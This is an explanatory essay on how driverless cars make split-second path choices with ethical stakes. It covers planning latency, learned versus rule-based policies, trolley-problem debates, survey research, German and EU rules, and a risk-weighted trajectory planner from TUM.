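# Split-second ethical decisions by learned systems, and situations they were never trained on

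## What is decided in a fraction of a second, and what makes it an ethical decision?

In a driverless car, a computer steers, accelerates and brakes. Several times a second, its software reads the cameras and other sensors, estimates what is nearby and where it is heading, and selects a path for the next few seconds. Some paths leave more room for a cyclist and less for an oncoming car. No human has time to approve the selection. The rule for selecting a path often comes from fitting software to recorded driving, or from trial and error in simulation, rather than from an engineer writing it by hand. Such a rule, which turns sensor input into actions, is called a learned policy. Its output is usually called a decision, which here means only that a computation has picked one action from several.

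Such cars are in ordinary commercial use. Waymo's driverless taxis have covered more than 200 million miles, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Aircraft, air-defence systems and trading programs also act faster than their operators can follow, but cars do so in streets full of people who never chose to deal with them.

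SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) sets out the usual scale for how much of the driving a machine does, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, by Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024), describes Levels 2 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while a person watches the road and stays responsible. At Level 3 the person may look away but must take over when the car gives a warning. Level 4 covers robotaxis, which need no driver within a limited area, and Level 5 would drive anywhere a human could. In SAE International's 2021 edition, avoiding crashes is part of the system's own job from Level 3 upwards.

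Levels 3 and 4 apply only within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system was built for. If the system fails or the car leaves that domain, a fallback, either a person or a second program, has to take control. If the car cannot continue its trip, the fallback is meant to bring it to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. In a 2022 commentary, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society called that term ambiguous. It could describe a car stopped on the hard shoulder or one stopped in a live traffic lane.

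### One planning cycle

A planning cycle is one pass of sensing, predicting and choosing a path. It is easiest to follow in a modular design, where a separate program does each job and passes its results to the next.

Sensing comes first. In Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, cameras deliver 20 to 30 images a second and the lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, delivers ten sweeps. Recognition then turns this raw data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, while a localisation program works out where the car is on the map. According to *COLA* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2023), the software avoids reacting to false detections by opening a record for a new object only after detecting it in several recent frames. Until then, the later stages ignore the object. At ten frames a second, waiting for a third sighting takes a fifth of a second.

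Prediction estimates where each road user will go next. Planning chooses a manoeuvre (keep the lane, change it, stop) and then computes an exact path. In Autoware, an open-source driving program, a state machine chooses the manoeuvre using a set of modes and conditions for switching between them. *VAP* (2024) describes how it switches the car from driving to stopping when a pedestrian is close. Control, the last stage and the one that needs the least computation, smooths the resulting commands and sends them to the steering, engine and brakes. The cycle then repeats, though each plan covers much more time than one cycle takes. The driving model in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) outputs 64 positions, a tenth of a second apart, so each plan covers more than six seconds and a newer one replaces it long before it runs out.

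*A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports stage-by-stage timings for Autoware on a full-size vehicle. One pass from sensor data to plan took 522 milliseconds on average: 91 for preparing the sensor data, 31 for localisation, 281 for recognition and 119 for planning. Most of that time, 369 milliseconds, was spent moving data between programs. One pass in a hundred took longer than 1,037 milliseconds. When Liu and colleagues ran Apollo on a server linked to a driving simulator, a pass took 74 milliseconds on average and 203 at worst. In the experimental system described in *Beyond Planning* (2026), recognition takes about 16 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond cycle.

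These figures do not measure quite the same thing, so it would be a mistake to rank the systems by them. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts the whole delay from sensor input to actuator output. He and Shi leave out the capture of the sensor data and the movement of brakes and steering. Liu and colleagues add a term that most measurements omit:

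$$t_{reaction} = t_{sensor} + t_{module} + t_{bubble}$$

Here $t_{sensor}$ is the wait between the hazard and the next sensor frame, $t_{module}$ is the total computing time of all stages, and $t_{bubble}$ is the time data spends queueing behind earlier work. With a lidar that sweeps ten times a second, $t_{sensor}$ alone can reach 100 milliseconds.

### Which steps are learned

Modular designs use learning mainly for recognition, which relies heavily on neural networks, and to a lesser degree for prediction. Planning and control have traditionally used explicit rules and numerical optimisation. But any module may mix signal processing, computer vision and machine learning, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026).

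An end-to-end design replaces the chain with a single network, or several trained jointly, to turn raw sensor data into a path or into steering and acceleration. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the usual training in two phases. The network first learns to imitate competent human drivers. Engineers then train it on difficult cases, many of them simulated, and reward outcomes such as wider safety margins. Even in these designs, some parts are ordinary code. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, examined NVIDIA's published program and found no learned component in the code that prepares the inputs or in the code that finally converts accelerations and curvatures into a path.

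Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are pursuing end-to-end systems. Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar, a claim that deserves some discount because Waymo is judging its competitors' method. Waymo's approach also differs less from theirs than this suggests. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), training signals pass through its whole model too, but the model also produces explicit objects and road elements along the way, and a separate program verifies each proposed path.

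The difference matters in practice for the ethical question because, when engineers wrote the planner, someone can look up the number that governs how closely the car passes a bicycle. A learned policy's passing distance results from its training, so people have to measure what the car does to find it.

### A pedestrian 25 metres ahead

A worked example shows what a few tenths of a second are worth. A car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, on a dry, level road. A pedestrian steps out and stays in its path. After a reaction time $t$ the car brakes at a constant 7 m/s² and does not swerve. Its stopping distance is

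$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed and $a$ the braking. The second term, the braking itself, comes to 13.8 metres whoever is driving. A system that reacts in 0.2 seconds covers another 2.8 metres first and stops in about 17 metres. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds covers 20.8 metres first and needs about 35. If the pedestrian is 25 metres away, the automated car stops with some 8 metres to spare. The human driver has only 4 metres left when the braking starts, and hits the pedestrian at about 42 km/h.

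This comparison is slightly too favourable to the machine. Liu and colleagues give 700 to 1,500 milliseconds as the typical range for human drivers, and a driver who reacted in 700 milliseconds would stop after 23.5 metres, just short of the pedestrian. Their figure for automated systems, less than 150 milliseconds, is what engineers expect, and not every system achieves it. On the assumptions above, any reaction faster than about 0.8 seconds avoids the collision. The Autoware vehicle's average pass takes 522 milliseconds, well under that limit, but the slowest one per cent of passes exceed it. At 1,037 milliseconds, the car would hit the pedestrian at about 24 km/h, even without counting the delays that He and Shi left out.

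So the average is a rather poor guide to safety, and slow passes are more likely in heavy traffic. Liu and colleagues found that heavy traffic multiplied prediction time by 1.5 and planning time by 1.8. More road users require more computation, in the situations that leave the least time for it. The researchers also measured how much delay a car can tolerate in various emergencies, by withholding the control command in a simulator until the car crashed. A car following another vehicle at 20 km/h with a 10-metre gap could tolerate 622 milliseconds. A car travelling at 25 km/h could tolerate 160 milliseconds when something emerged from behind an obstruction 3.9 metres ahead.

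At 30 km/h, even the slow human driver in the example would stop in 17.5 metres. The speed chosen well before the pedestrian stepped off the kerb affects whether they are hurt at least as much as what happens in the last second.

### Why the choice of path is an ethical one

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, calculated separately for each person. Every path a car could take exposes each person nearby to some risk. Suppose a car overtakes a cyclist while a motorcycle approaches in the opposite lane. Moving 30 centimetres towards the centre line lowers the cyclist's risk and raises the motorcyclist's. Waiting behind the cyclist until the motorcycle has passed lowers the risk to both but delays the passengers by a few seconds. Staying exactly in the middle of the lane is also a choice about how much room each person gets.

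The planner has to choose one of these paths, so it must rank them somehow, whether or not anybody thought of the ranking as a moral matter. In an end-to-end system, much of the ranking may come from imitating human drivers. Nebot and Berrio Perez consider it a strength that such systems learn human lane positioning and merging etiquette. Presumably the systems also learn good and bad human habits towards cyclists in the same way.

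Choosing a passing distance can be an ethical decision even without a dilemma, a situation in which every available action harms someone and the system must choose whom. Traffic law settles part of the question by setting a minimum distance, but above that minimum, giving one person more room still leaves someone else with less. A fleet also applies the same policy on every trip, so a few centimetres that no cyclist would notice on a single occasion consistently affect who carries the risk over millions of miles.

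*The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) gives another reason not to start from dilemmas. A car makes a sequence of choices, each with incomplete information about where people are and what they will do, whereas the agent in the trolley problem chooses once and knows what will follow. Roff argues that the morally important work is setting the objectives that the system learns to pursue. Dilemmas can still matter even if her description of the sequence is right, because they are the extreme case of the same division of risk, in which every available path is almost certain to harm someone.

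### Too little time, conflicting interests, an unfamiliar situation

Discussions of split-second ethics tend to run three difficulties together, and each of them can occur without the others.

The pedestrian at 25 metres is only a problem of time, because braking is right for everyone involved and a person stepping into the road is not unusual. At 10 metres, no computer could prevent the collision by braking, since braking alone takes 13.8 metres. In simulations, delay begins to matter abruptly. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), learned drivers completed more than 91 per cent of their routes with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay. With 200 milliseconds, they completed at most 8 per cent, and collision rates rose to between 83 and 100 per cent.

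Overtaking the cyclist is a problem of conflicting interests. There may be ten seconds to decide, and any driving data set will contain thousands of similar manoeuvres. More time or more data would give a better estimate of each person's risk, but wouldn't determine how much risk to the cyclist is acceptable to save the passengers a few seconds.

One unfamiliar situation, an example from Waymo, is a vehicle on fire ahead with a physically clear lane beside it. The car has time to stop, and no one's interests have to conflict. But software that has learned about lanes and obstacles may not detect a reason to stop.

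Late output and unfamiliar situations should be distinguished because they need different remedies, as Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*. They timed published driving models on a workstation graphics card and found that each plan took from 63 milliseconds to about 4 seconds. When they gave one leading model a deadline shorter than its computing time, it collided on 80 to 90 per cent of simulated routes. They argue that further training on local data can help a model with streets unlike those it learned from, but cannot make its output arrive sooner. Dealing with lateness takes faster computing or a controller that tolerates an old plan.

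In practice, a situation can be both unfamiliar and urgent, and each difficulty then makes the other worse. Waymo uses a vision-language model, a network that interprets images using knowledge learned from text, for scenes far outside the standard training data, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash site. It also reports that such models are too slow for real-time control, so the component best suited to unfamiliar scenes is the least able to help when a decision is urgent.

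### Rare events and novel situations

The training distribution is the range of situations from which a system's training data came, together with how often each occurs. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that examples of difficult cases may be "sparse or absent" in the data, which are different problems. A rare event is sparse, meaning it appears in the data but very seldom, while a novel situation is absent. Engineers can collect or simulate more examples of a rare event because they know what they are looking for. They have no list of novel situations to work from, so the system's response depends on how its policy extends what it learned from other cases. Roff warns that nothing guarantees a sensible result there.

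A fleet also encounters rare events far more often than a single driver does. An event that happens once per million miles would happen once a century, on average, to someone who drives 10,000 miles a year, and every few days to a fleet that drives millions of miles a week. Waymo writes of "one in a million events we navigate on a weekly basis".

Whether a situation counts as rare or novel depends on how finely one describes it. The burning vehicle is novel if the data contain no fires, but familiar if any stationary vehicle at the roadside counts as a match. This makes claims about novelty hard to assess. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that large end-to-end models respond appropriately to unusual pedestrian behaviour, construction zones and emergency vehicles, although nobody programmed those responses. But millions of hours of recorded driving contain plenty of construction zones and ambulances.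 The observation is therefore some evidence that learned policies can cope with uncommon events without hand-written rules, but very little evidence about how they behave in situations with no counterpart in the data.

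## Is the moral choice made by the machine or by its designers?

Basl and Behrends point out in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that most academic and public debate about the ethics of driverless cars has been about what the cars should do in a crash. Much of it borrows from the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway tram will kill five workers unless someone steers it onto another track, where it will kill one. Most people think that steering it away is permissible, but that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. The problem is to explain the difference, since the number of lives is the same in both cases.

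*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) lists what makes a driving situation a trolley case. The car must choose between two actions with known outcomes. Each action spreads benefits and burdens over at least two parties, and neither action can satisfy them all.

If a car follows a rule that somebody wrote down, it is roughly true that its designers made any moral choice it faces long before, when they built the software. This common answer is much less true of a car that follows a learned policy.

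### What people want the car to do

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of nearly 2,000 US residents in total. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated how designers should program cars, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Average approval for sacrificing the passenger was 23 per cent when this would save one pedestrian, and it rose with the number saved.

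Participants were much less keen to buy a car that minimises casualties. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying one was 19 out of 100, against 50 for a car that protects its passengers. In the last survey, the likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required cars to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and his co-authors call this a social dilemma, because people want others to ride in cars that they would not choose for themselves. They warn that a legal requirement could cause more deaths than it prevents, by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

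That warning is based on surveys about self-driving cars that respondents could not buy, in scenarios where every death was certain. An episode at Mercedes suggests that stated buying preferences are a poor guide to what the public will accept. According to *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023), a company representative said in 2016 that its self-driving cars would put their occupants first, which is what the surveys suggest buyers want. He withdrew the statement after an outcry.

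*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected judgements of this kind on a far larger scale. Its website showed visitors a car about to crash and what would happen if it stayed on course or swerved. In one scenario, the brakes have failed. Staying on course kills three elderly people crossing against the signal, and swerving kills the three passengers, one of them a boy. Visitors chose the outcome they preferred in 13 scenarios per session. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

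Because the researchers varied the factors together, they could estimate the effect of each one, averaged over all the others. They measured each effect as the probability of sparing characters with some attribute minus the probability of sparing characters with the opposite one. For age the difference was 0.49, so visitors spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. The strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

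Almost half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves. Their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion made little difference to their choices, and no subgroup reversed a preference. Countries differed more, and a clustering analysis of the 130 with at least 100 respondents found three groups, broadly Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern group than in the others. Respondents in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare people who crossed illegally.

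The visitors chose to take part, so the figures do not represent any country's population. Awad and colleagues reply that the more a country differs culturally from the United States in an independent survey of values, the more its answers differ too (a correlation of 0.49). This is good evidence that people did not answer at random, but it does little to show that their answers should guide policy. The researchers ask only that policymakers know about the answers. The philosopher John Harris, whose criticism Nyholm reports, thinks even that request is mistaken, because a society should settle matters of life and death through slow legal and moral deliberation rather than gut reactions to cartoons.

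### What the trolley case leaves out

Roff's objection that a car acts on incomplete information goes back at least to 2016, when Nyholm and Jilles Smids, and independently Noah Goodall, raised it. Kuipers, a computer scientist, develops the point in Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues (2021), *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles*, a roundtable of three engineers and a law professor. A car's sensors leave open a vast number of possible states of the street, each with some probability. The car's only options are to kill A or kill B in a tiny fraction of these states. The action that minimises expected harm is therefore likely to be an intermediate one that keeps the most probable result as far as possible from a catastrophe. For example, a car may brake and edge sideways to give the pedestrian a chance to step back.

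Physics further limits the car's options. Nyholm summarises an argument by Rebecca Davnall that a car in working order should simply brake hard when someone is within its braking distance, because that is always the safest course. In the earlier example of a car at 50 km/h, a pedestrian 10 metres ahead and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, braking cuts the speed at impact to about 35 km/h. Swerving would use tyre grip that the car needs to slow down. Davnall's argument assumes that the brakes work, so it does not apply to the brake-failure scenario on the Moral Machine website. Nyholm also discusses another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich, who doubts that a car could be going too fast to avoid a crash and yet have enough control to choose its victim.

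Trolley cases also leave out fault. The workers on the two tracks are equally innocent, whereas in traffic one person has often created the danger by driving recklessly. Frances Kamm and Antti Kauppinen argue that it may be fair for such a person to bear more of the risk. Kamm also thinks the trolley problem does not transfer directly to cars, and her view deserves some weight because she is one of the leading writers on the problem.

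Most critics think real dilemmas are very rare, which is plausible, but Awad and colleagues point out that they are hard to count. Drivers who died cannot report that they faced one, and survivors may not have noticed.

The objection with the most practical consequence is that the important choices come before the emergency. Learner drivers are taught to slow down in a narrow street in case something appears, and Kuipers calls such moments "upstream decision points". A car that had slowed to 30 km/h would have had no dilemma with the pedestrian. Himmelreich similarly regards extreme cases as a distraction from ordinary questions about crosswalks and the design of the whole traffic system, which a society has to answer by balancing competing interests.

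The decision to put a fleet on the road at all comes even earlier. Koopman, an engineer who works on vehicle safety, considers it far more pressing than trolley cases. He wanted driverless cars to be 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers, partly to leave a margin in case real streets turned out harder than the tests. Widen, the law professor, complained that the industry would not state its standard. A company might wait until it was confident that its cars were safer than people, or it might release less safe cars in the hope of improving them later, which would use other road users as test subjects. People in the company clearly make this decision, since they set the release date and have months to think about it.

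### What trolley cases can still be used for

Keeling accepts for the sake of argument that cars will never meet a trolley case, and denies that this makes the cases useless. No real gas is an ideal gas either, but the ideal gas law helps to predict how real ones behave. He sets out the standard model of a choice under uncertainty, in which the car should select the action

$$\arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{i=1}^{n} cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i)$$

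Here $A$ is the set of available actions, $\omega_i$ is one possible state of the world, and $cr(\omega_i)$ is the probability that the car assigns to it. The outcome of action $a$ in that state is $x_i$, and $u(x_i)$ is its moral value. The uncertainty that Nyholm and Smids emphasize is represented entirely by $cr$. Trolley cases help only with $u$, by showing which features of an outcome matter morally, and the expected value can't be calculated without some account of those features.

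Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A car could brake and let the skid continue, which would kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, which would kill him and save them. If harm were all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks braking is surely permissible, and concludes that the difference between doing harm and allowing it also matters.

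Keeling's reply answers the objection from uncertainty, but only for a modest use of trolley cases. These cases can refute a theory that one feature alone is decisive, but they cannot show how much weight any feature has. Counting millions of clicks is also different from looking for counterexamples. The reply does not answer the complaint about priorities, since a company could have an excellent account of $u$ and still deploy its cars too soon.

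### A car without a rule for dilemmas still does something

A planner that ranks paths by a single score needs no special rule for dilemmas. When every path scores badly, it picks the least bad one, using the same ranking it uses on an empty road. An end-to-end network has no separate rules at all. So Bonnefon and colleagues are wrong, if taken literally, to claim that programmers must write decision rules for dilemmas even if none ever occurs.

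A car in an unavoidable collision will behave in some way, whether an engineer designed that behaviour or it emerged from other rules. Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who worked with Ford on this question, makes this point in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). Manufacturers say that they program cars to be safe and do not program trolley problems. Some use a set of rules called responsibility-sensitive safety, which keeps certain distances around the car so that no collisions would occur if everyone followed the rules. These rules do not explicitly cover unavoidable collisions. Gerdes thinks the manufacturers' answer is fair, and that it is also fair to ask what the car would do.

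Because dilemmas are rare, it makes sense to spend little effort on them compared with speed, following distance and deployment. But their rarity doesn't justify refusing to find out how a car would behave in one. An engineer can put a simulated car in front of two pedestrians and watch what it does, whatever the architecture of its software.

### A driver's reflex and a designer's decision

People judge a driver's swerve leniently because the driver had no time to think. The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, an expert panel that advised the federal government in 2017, drew on the same idea. It held that a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully, but not necessarily culpably. Courts make such judgements after the event, considering the particular circumstances, and the commission did not think engineers could readily turn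 them into general instructions in advance. In English-speaking countries, the legal doctrine of necessity serves a similar purpose. Nyholm reports that Filippo Santoni de Sio has proposed it as a better starting point for driverless cars than ethical theory.

Designers cannot claim, as a driver can, that they had no time to think. They have months to consider what a car should do, and can take advice and run tests. But they must decide for a whole class of situations and for people they will never meet, while the driver sees the particular child and lorry. A designer's mistake also applies to every car in the fleet, which is a strong reason to hold designers to a higher standard even where they know less.

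One of the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues tested whether people draw this distinction. The 376 participants rated self-sacrifice to save pedestrians about equally moral whether a human driver or an algorithm performed it, with a median of 70 out of 100. They were more willing to have the law enforce it for algorithms than for drivers, but average support for enforcement stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the most favourable scenario, the 95 per cent confidence interval for average support was 33 to 46.

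Designers might try to avoid the problem by making cars choose as people do, and researchers have used virtual reality to study how people choose. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) reports that people driving a virtual car mostly tried to limit the total harm. In another virtual-reality experiment that year, Leon Sütfeld and colleagues fitted statistical models to people's choices. Such models, Nyholm explains, predict a choice from features of the collision, such as whether it involves a person or an animal. Sütfeld's group also varied the time available and found that severe time pressure made choices less consistent.

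The last result counts against using hurried human reactions as a standard. If the same person chooses differently in similar situations when rushed, part of what a car would copy is noise. Choices made with more time are steadier, but they are closer to survey answers than to reflexes, and the people making them know that nobody will die. More fundamentally, people can excuse a startled driver's reaction without recommending it, so their leniency does not entitle a company to install the same reaction in thousands of cars.

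A driving policy trained by imitation learns little about how people react in dilemmas, because recordings of competent driving contain a great deal of lane-keeping and very few moments in which every option harms someone. In a dilemma, the policy will extrapolate from how people drive on ordinary days.

### How much the designers of a learned policy decide

A rule might let a car cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist only when the opposite lane is empty. If a motorcycle is coming, and the car stays in its lane and hits the cyclist, it makes sense to say that the designers had already made the choice. Even then, the designers may not foresee every outcome, because several sensible rules can combine in ways that nobody worked through, as Gerdes's example of the distance rules suggests.

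A learned policy may contain no explicit moral rule that anyone could read. Keeling records the objection that trolley-based answers presuppose "top-down" engineering, in which someone states principles and the car applies them. A network fitted to recorded driving has no obvious place to insert a principle about doing and allowing harm. Its designers chose the training data, the outcomes to reward, the tests, and where and how fast the car may drive. These choices shape how the car responds to a burning vehicle or a person in an unusual costume, but they don't determine the response in a way the designers could have foreseen.

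Koopman reports that his team tested a commonly used computer vision system and found that it was weak at detecting people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests. With a little visual noise in the picture, the system missed people through long stretches of video, even though they were obvious to a human viewer. This weakness came from the data and the fitting procedure. No engineer wanted a car to endanger road workers in particular or would have written a rule with that effect, but the weakness still changed who bore the risk.

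He also explains why the usual checks miss such surprises. In conventional safety engineering, developers break a requirement down into detailed designs, then test upwards from the parts to the whole, so each test checks an explicit intention. In machine learning, much of the intention is only implicit in the training data, so it is hard to know which tests would confirm it. Wolf, another engineer at the roundtable, adds that a very small change in input can produce a completely different output. Good behaviour in two similar situations is therefore weak evidence about a third that lies between them.

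Developers can be responsible for a failure that nobody chose. They cannot foresee that yellow raincoats will be the problem, but they know that learned systems have failures of this kind. When they release a car knowing this, they accept a risk on behalf of people who had no say. Until someone finds the defect, developers are responsible for how carefully they searched and how much margin they left. After that, leaving the car in service is a deliberate decision, and whoever makes it is responsible for a known danger.

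Designers seem to be answerable for some behaviour they did not choose. People already think this way about an employer whose worker causes an accident, or an owner whose dog bites. Some people would go further and say that the designers decided everything, because they built the thing that acted. But using "decided" so broadly no longer distinguishes a company that wrote "protect the passenger" into its software from one whose network happens to behave that way.

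The opposite suggestion is that the machine itself makes the moral choice. Kuipers writes that a driverless car can be seen as a risky technology like nuclear power, in which case the people who weigh its costs and benefits do the ethical thinking. It can also be seen as an agent that builds its own model of the world and makes its own ethical decisions, so its developers have to understand how it represents ethical knowledge. The second view may describe future systems better. For present ones, calling the car an agent adds little to the claim that a computation selected a path, and it doesn't identify anyone who can pay compensation or explain themselves in court. Kuipers also demands that developers explain, before deployment, how the robot represents and uses ethical knowledge. That is reasonable on either view, but hard to do for a learned policy.

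### Duties to other road users

The proposal that Gerdes described to Stanford HAI bases a car's choices on traffic law, and on the appeal decisions and jury instructions that interpret it, rather than on counting casualties. Every driver owes the others a duty of care, and normally fulfils it by following the rules. Under the proposal, a car may break a rule only if it must do so to avoid a collision and can still fulfil its duty to everyone else. For example, it may cross a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist when nothing is coming the other way.

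A conflict arises when someone else breaks their duty, for instance by running a red light. The car still owes that person care and should do everything physically possible to avoid a collision, but without endangering anyone who was not already involved. It does not compare that person's likely injuries with those of people in the next lane. Gerdes argues that no system could reliably make that comparison in the time available, and that a manufacturer whose car took one life to save five would probably face significant liability. He expects that engineers can write his principles down as requirements, such as a safe following distance and a prudent speed.

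Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He argues that cars should not swerve to avoid someone unless they can do so without putting others at risk, and that this holds even if one should divert the tram in the standard trolley case.

One attraction of this approach is that the car needs no information about anyone's age or occupation and no forecast of who would survive. But a strict ban on imposing risk would forbid almost every manoeuvre, even the small shift away from a cyclist described earlier, so the principle needs a threshold, and setting one requires comparing risks. The principle is also less helpful when no person caused the danger. Gerdes lists mechanical failures, fallen trees and sinkholes among the remaining causes of collisions, and these involve no rule-breaker with whom to resolve the conflict. The many survey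 participants who would sacrifice one person to save ten would also find the result wrong in some cases, though a legal system need not follow their view.

### The German rules and what became law

The German commission combined the aim of reducing total harm with limits on how a car may do so. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan report in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* that, under the commission's first principles, the purpose of automated driving is safety, and licensing such systems is unjustifiable unless they promise at least a reduction in harm. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life. In Rule 8, the commission held that true dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another, depend too much on the actual situation to be standardised, or to be programmed in a way that is beyond ethical dispute.

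Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age. It also forbids those who create a traffic risk from sacrificing uninvolved people, which is close to Gerdes's principle. Whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many remains open. Awad and colleagues note that the ban on using age conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in their data. They do not argue that policymakers must follow that preference, but they predict a strong backlash when a driverless car sacrifices children.

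The roundtable's engineers and lawyer agree with the commission on personal features, partly on principle and partly because the information would be unreliable. Koopman gives the example of a car that extra-protects hospital staff and recognises them by their scrubs. Staff in ordinary clothes would not get the extra protection, and other pedestrians would start wearing scrubs to get it.

The commission could only advise, but German law has since made its ban on considering personal features binding. A 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act, which allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas, requires them to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and, where a danger to human lives is unavoidable, does not weight those lives by personal characteristics. The European Union's 2022 technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles contain a similar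 ban, and also forbid the car to put its passengers' lives above those of people outside it. Neither law settles whether the system may consider the number of people at risk.

Both fit a hand-written planner better than a learned policy. A network may have no weight attached to age and still leave some people less safe than others because it recognises them less reliably. Koopman mentions wheelchair users, who rarely appear in randomly sampled training data. A developer can comply with the ban in the design and still unknowingly release a car that treats people unequally.

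## How can ethical weights be computed fast enough to steer a vehicle?

A car can divide risk according to a stated principle only if someone turns the principle into arithmetic that the car can finish within a planning cycle. The most detailed attempt is a planner from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), described in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023). For every path it considers, the planner estimates the risk to each person nearby. A neural network predicts how other road users will move. The rest, including the moral part, is ordinary code with weights that anyone can read and change.

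### From many paths to a shortlist

Each cycle starts with a set of candidate paths. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) says each path covers two seconds, with ten positions a second. This way of planning is common. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) describes FrenetiX, an open-source planner that also generates candidates. It discards those that are unsafe or physically impossible, then picks the one with the lowest cost, a score that its user defines. The TUM planner differs mainly in what its cost includes.

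The planner first sorts the candidate paths into four levels. The lowest level contains paths the car cannot physically drive. The next contains paths that would lead to a collision, the third contains paths whose risk exceeds a limit called the maximum acceptable risk, $R_{max}$, and the highest contains valid paths. The planner chooses only from the highest level that contains any path, so it can exceed $R_{max}$ only when no valid path exists.

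If there are valid paths, the planner picks the one with the lowest total cost:

$$J_{total}(u) = J_{risk}(u) + J_{comfort}(u) + J_{mobility}(u)$$

Here $u$ is the path, the comfort term penalises harsh movements, and the mobility term penalises slow progress. If no valid path exists, the planner minimises $J_{risk}$ alone until one reappears. This follows the view of a European Commission expert group that a dilemma is the limiting case of managing risk.

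The limit also determines which manoeuvre the car attempts. In the researchers' example, a car could overtake some cyclists or stay behind them. Only overtaking would exceed $R_{max}$, so the car stays behind, however much time it loses. The limit cannot be zero, because a car that accepted no risk would never move. Speed limits reflect a similar compromise between danger and traffic flow, though nobody states it as a number. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023) proposes weighing risk against benefit, as regulators do for medicines, and attempts a first estimate by comparing driverless cars with other forms of transport. In its 2,000 simulated scenarios, lower limits reduced risk.

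### The risk to each person

For each path, the planner calculates the risk to each road user as

$$R(u) = \max_t \; p_t(u)\,H_t(u)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of a collision at time $t$ and $H_t$ is the harm that such a collision would cause. The network that predicts movement gives a most likely path for each road user, with a normal distribution around it to express the uncertainty. From this distribution and the shapes of the two bodies, the planner works out $p_t$.

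Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends largely on how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, the change is

$$\Delta v_A = v_{rel}\,\frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

where $m$ is mass and $v_{rel}$ is the speed of one relative to the other, which depends on both speeds and on the angle between their directions. Suppose a car weighing 1,500 kilograms hits a standing pedestrian weighing 75 kilograms at 50 km/h. The pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2. The planner converts the change into harm with

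$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1\Delta v - c_{area}}}$$

Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the coefficients from US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The term $c_{area}$ depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. The result approximates the probability of a serious injury or worse. The researchers deliberately did not rank death above a lifelong disability, and they left out age, sex and property damage.

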